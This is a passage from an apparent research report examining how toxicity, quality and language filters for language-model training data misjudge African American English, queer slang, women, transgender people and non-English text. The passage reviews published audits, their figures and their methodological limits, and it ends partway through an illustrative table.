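Human judges can be wrong too. Sap and colleagues showed that crowd workers found tweets in African American English less offensive once they were told the dialect. The safest reference is a set of documents that several speakers of the dialect have each judged after seeing the whole document and its source, but not the classifier's score. A few hundred such judgements per group would be enough to measure a language model's error rate for that group and correct for it when the model judges the rest. Judges should also say separately whether the text is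 unsuitable for a general audience, which is what the classifier learned to predict, and whether it is morally objectionable, which is what moral commentary responds to.

### What quality filtering changes before the audit begins

Before the selecting classifier scores any documents, other filters determine which ones are in the corpus and how often each appears. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe building Dolma 3 from 252.6 billion web documents. They removed 84.6% with simple rules, such as a list of blocked sites, length limits and a language detector that kept only documents containing English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

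They then rated the quality of each document with a small classifier. Its examples of good text were chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and ELI5, a collection of questions and plain-language explanations; its examples of bad text were ordinary web pages. The classifier therefore gives higher ratings to text that resembles a helpful explanation more than a typical web page, which could put casual writing at a disadvantage whatever its content.

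Ettinger and colleagues divided the documents into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers. In the example they plot, they drop the lowest 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times, the maximum they allow. About 3.15 billion of the 9.7 billion web documents ended up in the final mix. Because they rank documents within each topic, a topic isn't excluded for having low scores overall. But they rank documents in a dialect against all the others on the same topic, so low scores can still exclude them. A separate step set the topic proportions and gave much more weight to science and software. Source code and safety data sheets, two of the classifier's typical false positives, probably belong to those topics.

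Other developers are adopting the method. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Olmo 3 in setting a repeat rate for each of twenty quality tiers. It compares quality classifiers mainly by how efficiently models learn from the text each classifier ranks highly. A classifier could do well by that measure and still rank text in some dialects too low.

Repetition multiplies the selecting classifier's errors, because every copy of a flagged document gets its own reflection. The table uses invented quality ratings to show the combined effect of dropping and repeating documents on groups A and B. It assumes that documents between the bottom and top tiers appear once and that selection rates are the same in every tier.

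| Per 1,000 original documents | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 400 | 600 |
| Kept once | 550 | 390 |
| Kept in seven copies | 50 | 10 |
| Total copies in the corpus | 900 | 460 |
| Flagged copies | 39 | 47 |
| Copies in the benign sample | 43 | 21 |
| All annotated copies | 82 | 68 |

The classifier still flags group B's text more than twice as often as group A's, and the training data contains only about half as much of it, so there is less unannotated writing by group B to balance the comments. An auditor who compared comment counts might see little cause for concern, because group B now has fewer comments than group A in total, 68 against 82, and only slightly more on flagged text.

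The assumption about tiers could be wrong in either direction. If the quality filter drops most of the documents that the selecting classifier would have wrongly flagged, the gap in the final corpus will be smaller than in the original pool. If the filter mostly drops a group's plain, harmless posts and keeps that group's essays on racism or policing, the gap could grow.

The auditor therefore needs to count copies as well as distinct documents. A wrongly flagged document that appears seven times counts as one error when measuring the classifier's accuracy, but the model trains on all seven copies. Ettinger and colleagues released both the final mix and the pool from before quality filtering, so an auditor can also measure how much of each group's writing was lost before any moral commentary was added.

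## Checking which dialects the filters flag or drop

Nobody seems to have published the SafeLM classifier's error rates by dialect, so the evidence has to come from studies of other filters, mostly on African American English. Those filters range from word lists to language models, and the studies differ in how well they separate dialect from what tends to come with it, such as swearing, topic and informality.

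### Tweets and a word list

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech, harassment, sexism or other abuse. They then ran the classifiers on samples from two pools of tweets, 1.1 million by people who wrote mostly in Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in White-aligned language. They sorted the writers with the same dialect model that Sap and colleagues used.

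The classifiers gave Black-aligned tweets nearly every negative label more often, usually 1.4 to 2.7 times as often. The exceptions were labels for racism, which they hardly ever assigned. The table shows the results for three of the collections, with the rate for Black-aligned tweets first in each pair.

| Label | All tweets | Tweets with a reclaimed slur | Tweets with a sexist insult |
|---|---|---|---|
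| Collection 1: hate speech | 4.9% / 1.9% | 57.8% / 64.5% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| Collection 1: offensive | 17.3% / 6.5% | 41.8% / 34.7% | 98.8% / 99.1% |
| Collection 2: hateful | 11.1% / 6.1% | 91.2% / 93.0% | 7.4% / 2.7% |
| Collection 2: abusive | 17.8% / 8.0% | 8.6% / 6.7% | 92.5% / 96.8% |
| Collection 3: harassment | 3.2% / 2.3% | 8.5% / 7.8% | 9.9% / 9.1% |

The two columns on the right help show whether differences in swearing explain the gaps. The slur occurred in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones, and the insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed.

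These two words can't explain most of the overall gap. The classifier trained on collection 1 gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of White-aligned ones, a difference of nearly 14 percentage points. The two words occur in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets, so they account for at most 4 of those points. The rest could come from other swearwords, differences in topic, real differences in abuse or the dialect itself. Davidson and colleagues had no human judgements of these tweets and acknowledge that they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

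*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of web pages widely used to train language models. C4's makers had dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which originated in a search engine's autocomplete feature. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list and sorted the pages by their most likely dialect. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in other varieties. Of the remaining pages, 97.8% were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English.

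A word list is a crude filter because a single match in a long page triggers it, regardless of who uses the word or why. A classifier that reads the whole passage could do much better, so the 42% is a reason to be wary of word lists but not an estimate for the classifier that Minder and colleagues used.

### How much of the dialect the corpora contain

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect model over 12 open pretraining corpora. They counted a document as African American English if the model rated that variety most likely. The table gives a selection.

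| Corpus | Documents | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, has the lowest share of documents in the dialect, and the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the highest. Filtering may not be the only reason, since the corpora draw on different sources. The two versions of C4 make a better comparison because they differ only in the word list. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents in the dialect without the list and 280,604 with it. The list removed 37% of the documents in the dialect, compared with about 8% of all documents. This is close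 to what Dodge and colleagues had found.

All these shares depend on the dialect model, which performs badly on web pages. Three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 texts the model had selected. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model had assigned a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those at 0.9 or above. Many of the wrongly selected pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, full of words that signal the dialect on Twitter, where the model's training data came from. Others were in different varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole.

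Cautious researchers usually accept only documents that the model gives a probability of at least 0.8 of being in the dialect. That may work for tweets, but it makes a sample of web pages worse. How often the model misses pages that speakers of the dialect wrote is still unmeasured, so the true shares could be higher or lower than those in the table.

Even text with real features of the dialect may not come from its speakers. Of the C4 texts where the annotators found such features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to be by a human. The others included posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents the dialect model picked out in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators judged 28.9% of the texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce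 stereotypes, but they agreed very little with each other on these two questions.

The word list also changed the mix of dialect features in the remaining text. Omitting a form of "be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that such a filter may affect speakers differently depending on region and class.

Some pages labeled "African American English" are advertisements, lyrics or mockery, so an auditor who counts every flagged page as a wrong done to a speaker would overstate the harm. A flag on a page that mocks the dialect may be correct. When speakers of the dialect check a sample of the labels, they should also record whether each page seems to be written by a speaker, and the auditor should report separate error rates for the pages that do.

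### How 16 filters score the dialect

Deas and colleagues went on to test 16 filters that developers use or have considered for pretraining data. They include a detector of English, a toxicity classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments, classifiers that compare a page with reference texts such as Wikipedia, and language models that rate quality directly. To put their outputs on one scale, the team converted each score x to

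z = (x − mean) / standard deviation,

with the sign arranged so that a higher z means the filter is more likely to keep the text.

In the main test, the filters scored equal numbers of pages in African American English and mainstream White English from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the English detector and the toxicity classifier, gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia. But three other filters also used Wikipedia as a reference, alone or with other sources, and at least two of them scored the dialect lower, so these results don't establish that Wikipedia is a fairer standard of quality.

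The result, 13 out of 16, is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The team selected pages with a dialect probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the speakers had confirmed only about 30% of texts in that range as African American English. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the selected pages were search terms and other junk text, which a quality filter should score low.

Another test avoided this problem by using text from known sources: transcripts of conversations with speakers, hip-hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other two sources, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Deas and colleagues had expected the filters to favor the conversations because they contain fewer of the words typical of lyrics and social media. But all the texts in this test are in the dialect, so it can't show whether the filters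 penalize the dialect relative to mainstream English. The texts also differ greatly in length, with lyrics on average more than 20 times as long as tweets. And since transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online, keeping more of them adds little text to a corpus made from web pages.

The scores are averages and don't measure removal rates. One of the 16 filters was trained on much the same examples of good text as Dolma 3's quality filter, but an auditor still couldn't work out from its average score how many of a dialect's documents would land in the tiers that Dolma 3 drops or repeats.

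### Separating dialect from unfamiliarity

A filter trained on standard English might misjudge dialect because it handles any unusual text badly, not because it has learned to link the dialect with harm. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) includes a control for this. The method carries over to web documents, but the error rates don't, because the filters screen image-generator prompts, which are mostly short descriptions of scenes.

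They started with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in standard American English. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote each prompt in five other varieties: African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues then measured how far each rewrite had moved from the original, using text embeddings from a model called CLIP. Next they added random typing errors to the original prompt (wrong letters, missing letters, swapped letters) and adjusted their number until the misspelled prompt had moved equally far. The measure of bias is

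bias gap = flag rate for the dialect version − flag rate for the misspelled version.

If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the gap would be close to zero. The table shows the percentage-point change in two filters' flag rates on harmless prompts. In standard English, NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of these prompts and LatentGuard 3.8%.

| Variety | NSFW-T: dialect | NSFW-T: typing errors | LatentGuard: dialect | LatentGuard: typing errors |
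|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled for African American English but barely changed with typing errors, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the increase. LatentGuard's rate also roughly doubled for African American English, but typing errors alone produced most of that rise, leaving a bias gap of only 1.2 points.

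LatentGuard's bias was larger on harmful prompts, where its detection rate was 15.1 points higher for African American English than for standard English. The bias gap was larger still, at 18.8 points, because the typing errors in the control made LatentGuard miss some harmful prompts. Misspelling a word like "grotesque" can hide the cue a filter needs, so comparison with the control exaggerates the effect of dialect on harmful text.

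The third filter, OpenAI's moderation service, hardly ever flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed more harmful ones in dialect. It detected 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

Indian English, by contrast, barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged prompts. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the filters react to features of marginalised dialects and not to unfamiliar grammar. But by their own description, Indian English keeps the grammar of standard American English and differs mainly in vocabulary and pronunciation, so this result can't show how the filters handle unfamiliar grammar. It does rule out the simpler explanation that prompts get more flags just because they differ more from the originals. The harmless Indian English prompts had moved about as far from the originals as the Singaporean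 ones (similarities of 0.75 and 0.74), yet only the Singaporean ones got more flags. Jamaican English also complicates their reading, because it is stigmatised too, yet NSFW-T flagged it less often than standard English.

Informality is another possible cause. The standard prompts read like a photographer's notes, while many of the rewrites are chatty. The African American English version of one bedroom scene describes the bed as "all messed up", and some Chicano English versions add "and stuff". Casual rewrites in mainstream English would be a useful extra control. If NSFW-T flagged those too, casual style would account for part of the penalty.

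The rewrites are also a language model's imitation of each dialect, and no native speakers checked them. Kim and colleagues had a different model translate them back into standard English, and a third model gave the translation the same harm rating as the original in 94.9% of cases. This is good evidence that the rewrites preserved the meaning, but not evidence that anyone would write this way.

Their retraining experiment is more relevant to the classifier that selects documents. They trained a small classifier on their own prompts, varying the share in dialect while keeping the total fixed. When they trained it only on standard English, its false positive rate for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. The difference fell to 5.2 points with 0.5% of the training prompts in dialect, and to 0.1 with 1%, or roughly 40 prompts. The task was easy,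 since the classifier ended up almost perfect and the test prompts came from the same translator as the training prompts. A classifier for web text would probably need more dialect examples.

The SafeLM classifier probably had far fewer examples of African American English. If the share that Deas and colleagues measured holds for the 30,000 FineWeb texts in its training mixture, about nine of them would be in the dialect, and fewer than half of those might be genuine. The 4chan posts and Jigsaw comments may contain more of it, but they would strengthen the link between dialect and harm because they serve as examples of toxic text.

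### Topic, swearing and newer models

People who write in different dialects also write about different things, so samples of their posts differ in both dialect and topic. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in a large collection of labelled tweets were both associated with African American English and disproportionately labelled abusive. A classifier trained on such data could learn to penalise the topic, the dialect or both.

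Tests of how classifiers treat text about different groups can also mislead when the wording differs between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a language model used as a hate-speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison used the same wording across groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups.

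Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools that score toxicity or sentiment, using text from YouTube, Twitter and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the tools showed bias against African American English expressions even after statistical controls for grammar, types of word and meaning. Because the data included interviews, the result is less likely to be an accident of what people discuss on Twitter.

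Swearing is harder to control for, because holding it fixed assumes that it means the same thing in every dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on models that detect emotions, using labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Half the tweets had many features of African American English, and for that half the study accepted only the judgements of African American speakers of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets with many dialect features, compared with 25% of the others. Features that involve profanity were more strongly associated with the ratings of the models and of people who don't speak the dialect than with the speakers' own ratings. Swearing therefore explains part of the gap, but that part is still an error, so a study that controls for swearing will understate the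 bias. Only three speakers of the dialect supplied labels, however, and a model that misreads anger won't necessarily misjudge harm.

Most of the early classifiers were simple by today's standards, and Davidson and colleagues noted that better ones might reduce or worsen the bias. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), a more capable neural network trained on the Jigsaw comments gave tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for standard English. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and took the dialect labels from the usual model, so the comparison can't separate bias from content. He also didn't test the recommended successor, the Detoxify library, which Korbak and colleagues used for their tags.

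Language models do better in many ways, but they still have this problem. Dorn and colleagues found that models based on GPT also falsely detected anger more than twice as often in African American English. They tested GPT-4o-mini, which may have labelled the SafeLM training data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave recent models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in both varieties, and every family of models did worse in African American English. A simple probe could also identify a problem's dialect from the internal activity of nine open models with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier built on models like these can therefore use dialect as a cue, and whether it does depends on its training labels.

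Yang also reports a more encouraging result for classifiers like SafeLM's, which work from an embedding of the text. In a recent embedding model, tweets in African American English and their standard rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts, so the embedding captures mostly meaning. Reward models were inconsistent. They gave words found only in African American English higher scores than words found only in standard English, but often penalised the dialect in complete answers, depending on the task and the model. An auditor who tested single words could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested whole documents.

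Anyone could test the SafeLM classifier directly with matched texts and the typing-error control. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes suitable ToxiGen statements in several dialects, with human judgments of their toxicity. Testers would need to leave out any statements that Maini and colleagues trained on.

### What the errors become when filters select for commentary

When a toxicity classifier selects documents for annotation, dialects it flags too often also get too much commentary. If developers had used C4's word list to choose pages to annotate rather than pages to delete, 42% of pages in African American English would have been annotated as harmful text, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Adding a random 5% of the remaining pages would bring the totals to about 45% and 11%. When a classifier misses harm in a dialect, as OpenAI's moderation service did,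 insults and threats in that dialect get too little commentary.

An audit of the reflections alone would never find documents that a quality filter wrongly removed, because those documents never reach the annotation stage. If the filter removes much of the text in a dialect, the remainder may be mostly lyrics, advertising and imitations of the dialect.

Nobody has published the share of African American English in Dolma 3. If it lies between the shares in DCLM-Baseline and the original Dolma, the dialect model would identify 50,000 to 600,000 documents as African American English in the 500-million-document corpus that Minder and colleagues annotated. If the selecting classifier wrongly flagged a tenth of these, 5,000 to 60,000 of the 51.4 million annotated documents would carry unwarranted comments. A random sample of 1,000 annotated documents would contain at most about one of them, so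 an auditor would need to search for the dialect first and sample from the results.

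## Checking which communities and topics the filters flag or drop

Text by members of a community, text about the community, and text on topics that affect it need separate checks. For trans people, examples are a trans woman's gardening blog, a news profile of a trans politician, and a hospital's page on hormone treatment. A classifier that reacts to the word "transgender" would probably flag the profile but not the blog, so results for one kind of text don't apply to another.

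Moral commentary would also have a different effect in each case. Comments on a community's own writing could train a model to respond disapprovingly to how its members express themselves. Comments on text about them put moral remarks next to their names. If documents are annotated because of their topic, the model may learn to respond cautiously whenever it comes up, which does the most harm to people who need information about it.

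### Women's names in flagged text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers remove harmful text. They identified eight strategies, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and lists of blocked websites. They found no mention of any strategy for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and newer reports tended to disclose less than older ones. Outsiders can therefore test only the filters that developers have made public or described in enough detail to rebuild.

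Stranisci and Hardmeier re-ran seven such filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. They used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to find the gender and origin of people named on the pages, then counted how many mentions of these people each filter removed. In the table, "post-colonial" roughly means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

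| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
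| Quality, modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Three of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier examined removed mentions of women much more often than mentions of men. Origin had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. Their conclusion that these filters always affect women most is slightly too strong, because Perspective hardly distinguishes between the groups and HateBase removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

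These gaps have little effect when filters delete text. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before C4's word list is applied and 21.2% afterward. The gaps would matter much more if developers used the same filters to choose text for annotation, because women account for 33% of the mentions flagged by C4's list, 44% of those flagged by Dolma's classifier and 51% of those flagged by profanity-check. In the resulting training data, women would make up a much larger share of the mentions beside moral comments than of the mentions elsewhere.

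Many of those flags may be correct. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the top five occupations in the unfiltered text. Nobody judged whether the flagged sentences were harmful, so the gap could come from pornography, false alarms or both. Some flags were certainly false alarms, because one of the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list was the phrase "married to". The method also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

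The quality filters had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men. The one modelled on pages linked from Reddit would raise women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%, a bigger change than any of the harm filters makes. Neither quality filter was very effective at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based one removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences would be about a quarter more common in the filtered corpus than in the original.

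### An audit of text that filters had already flagged

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at more groups in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested C4's word list, HateBase, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guard models, which are language models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs: Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge from an academic benchmark, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

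| Sentences that mention | C4's word list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

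Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems flag transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Their numbers don't establish this, because they come from 72,659 sentences that, by the team's description, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, rather than from ordinary text. C4's list flagged about half of these sentences, compared with at most 4.2% of any group's mentions in the earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier.

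Selecting sentences this way can create a gap where none exists. Suppose C4's list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 20 of every 1,000 about cisgender people. The other filters flag another 5 sentences about transgender people and another 20 about cisgender people. The list then flags 20 of the 25 flagged sentences about transgender people, or 80%, and 20 of the 40 about cisgender people, or 50%. These percentages are close to the published figures, even though the list flags both groups at the same rate and the filters together flag more sentences about cisgender people. The guard models' rates could follow the same pattern, because their decisions agree with the word list's more than with any other filter's.

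The published numbers also don't fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so some sentences must have entered the sample in another way. The figures for Central America are suspiciously uniform and may come from many copies of similar text, such as advertising for sexual services. Settling the question would require running the same systems on a random sample of sentences about each group and having people judge the results.

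The audit is more informative about topics. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models. These figures probably overstate the error rate, because the team deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and because a reader can find a sentence harmful and still want to keep it.

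The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, followed by its political viewpoint. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, and one student wanted to keep it for people with the condition. Sex work was a difficult subject because the students' reasons conflicted. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, but to keep 22 others, some of them similar advertisements, so that sex workers would not disappear from the data. If developers annotate such text instead of removing it, they still have to decide whether an escort's advertisement needs a moral comment and whom the comment should criticise.

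The choice of classifier also determines which topics get comments. On 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, a third of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property and another third were for privacy, while 23% of Qwen3Guard's flags were for "politically sensitive" topics. A developer who replaced one guard model with the other would get a persona focused on different topics, even with the same constitution.

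### Queer slang and the Dolma pipeline

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) provides text closer to a community's own speech. Its 3,405 harmless sentences contain over 500 queer slang terms and come from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles. The team checked each sentence for meaning and harm, and 33 volunteers, most of them queer, reviewed part of the collection. The writers are not always queer, since screenwriters wrote the subtitles, and reviewers often disagreed about whether a writer belonged to the group in question.

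Dolma's toxicity classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of these sentences, and a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some ordinary expressions from drag culture, such as "throw shade", scored about as high. Many of these expressions come from Black and Latino communities, so errors on queer slang and errors on African American English can affect the same people.

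Veloso and colleagues also assembled 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged about 6% of the harmless sentences but missed 71% of the harmful ones. The ToxiGen classifier flagged 31% of the harmless sentences and missed 20% of the harmful ones. Dolma's classifier looks fairer to queer speakers only if missed abuse is ignored. Neither result shows whether the classifiers treat queer slang worse than other slang, because the test had no comparison set of equally informal sentences from other people.

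Another analysis asked where in the pipeline queer slang gets lost. Veloso and colleagues took a model trained on the Dolma corpus and measured how well it predicts sentences with each slang term, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log p(text) / (number of bytes × log 2).

A higher value means the model predicts the text less well. If the toxicity filter had removed most of the text containing certain terms, the model should predict those terms badly, and they should have high toxicity scores. But the values did not correlate significantly with toxicity scores. The model predicted terms with low quality scores worse, which led the team to suggest that quality filters might be responsible.

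This is a reasonable lead, but the evidence is weak. The team compared terms with one another and didn't count how many documents each filter removed. Rare or oddly spelled words are hard to predict and may also score low on quality, so the correlation could arise without any filtering. Counting each term before and after each step of the pipeline would test this directly.

If quality filters are responsible, text about queer people written by others would make up a larger share of what remains. Veloso and colleagues found some sign that this matters. Across 25 training corpora, models that predicted queer slang better tended to be more biased against queer people (a correlation of −0.34 between bits per byte and bias, not statistically significant). They suspect that much of the text with queer slang in those corpora is hostile or written by outsiders. When they trained a model further on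 their own harmless sentences, its bias score fell.

### What quality filters prefer

Research on whose writing counts as good began with a filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, an early large language model. The filter favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and articles popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They compared each school's average score, from 0 to 1, with facts about its area.

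Scores were higher for schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated places. With other factors held constant, schools in an entirely rural county scored 0.069 lower than those in an entirely urban one, and a doubling of local house prices added 0.010. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had a much larger effect. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher, and those about sport scored 0.25 higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05.

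Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) extended this to 10.3 million websites whose owners had written a page about themselves. They extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location and tested ten filters, some for quality and some for English. They didn't examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. To compare filters, they removed the 10% of pages that scored lowest on each one, so a filter whose scores didn't differ between groups would remove 10% of every group.

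Topic again affected the quality scores most. A filter like GPT-3's removed 21% of pages from sites about homes and 33% of those by home inspectors. One modelled on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "mama" or "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower overall. But all the filters gave higher scores to individuals' pages than to organisations', partly because many companies' pages are lists of products. This makes a general bias against amateur writing less likely than the school newspaper results suggested.

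Lucy and colleagues also found that filters can favor religious pages. If a common English detector kept only the 10% of pages it scored highest, it would keep 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 21% of pages from sites about God and church. This isn't evidence about toxicity classifiers, which detect different features.

The English detectors gave Asian pages the lowest English scores, even when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some pages contained several languages, and the detectors also mistook local names for another language.

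Only some of this applies to current corpora. Dolma 3 ranks documents within each topic, so its quality classifier's preference for an essay over a chatty post still matters, but a preference for news over home repair doesn't. Stranisci and Hardmeier's versions of the quality filters also removed more mentions of men than of women, which complicates the expectation that such filters always favour the powerful.

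### Harm that classifiers don't recognise

A classifier can also fail a community by missing the abuse its members face. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five systems on sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences are harmless but look hateful, such as those that quote an insult to condemn it. Others are implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed.

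| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The word list contained Hindi words only in their native script and recognised nothing in the Hindi text. It therefore flagged no harmless Hindi, and an audit of false positives alone would rank it as perfectly fair to Hindi speakers. Better models also performed unevenly across languages. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard missed 15.0% of implicit hate in English and 49.7% in Arabic. The larger version missed only 8.6% in English but even more than the smaller one in Arabic. PolyGuard had higher rates of both false positives and missed hate in Arabic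 than in English, so Arabic speakers would get more unwarranted flags and less protection.

The sentences come from templates, and the harmless ones are deliberately difficult, so the rates would be much lower on ordinary web pages. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to chatbots. Two of the paper's three authors founded a company that develops harm-detection systems and the third advises it, which gives them an interest in showing that existing tools fall short. However, they didn't test their own product, and their code and results are public.

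Coded or indirect harm is hard to recognise even in English. The paper gives the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about "our chats". The same message may be a step in grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, or about a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. The authors know of no public dataset in any language that uses such pairs to test for grooming, coercion or scams.

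Posts that mix English with Hindi or Arabic can still get into Dolma 3. If the classifier that selects documents for reflections misses the abuse in these posts, most will get no reflection. The training data could then include objections after insults against one group but not after equally cruel insults against another. No one has tested whether models learn from this difference.

### When a topic does contain more harmful text

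Some topics attract more abuse than others. Pages about racism include racist pages, and pages about home repair hardly ever do, so a good classifier should flag more of the pages about racism. Forcing it to flag equal shares would be a mistake. Different selection rates therefore don't prove bias, but error rates can show whether there is also bias. The numbers here are invented, with 10,000 documents on each topic.

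| | Racism | Home repair |
|---|---|---|
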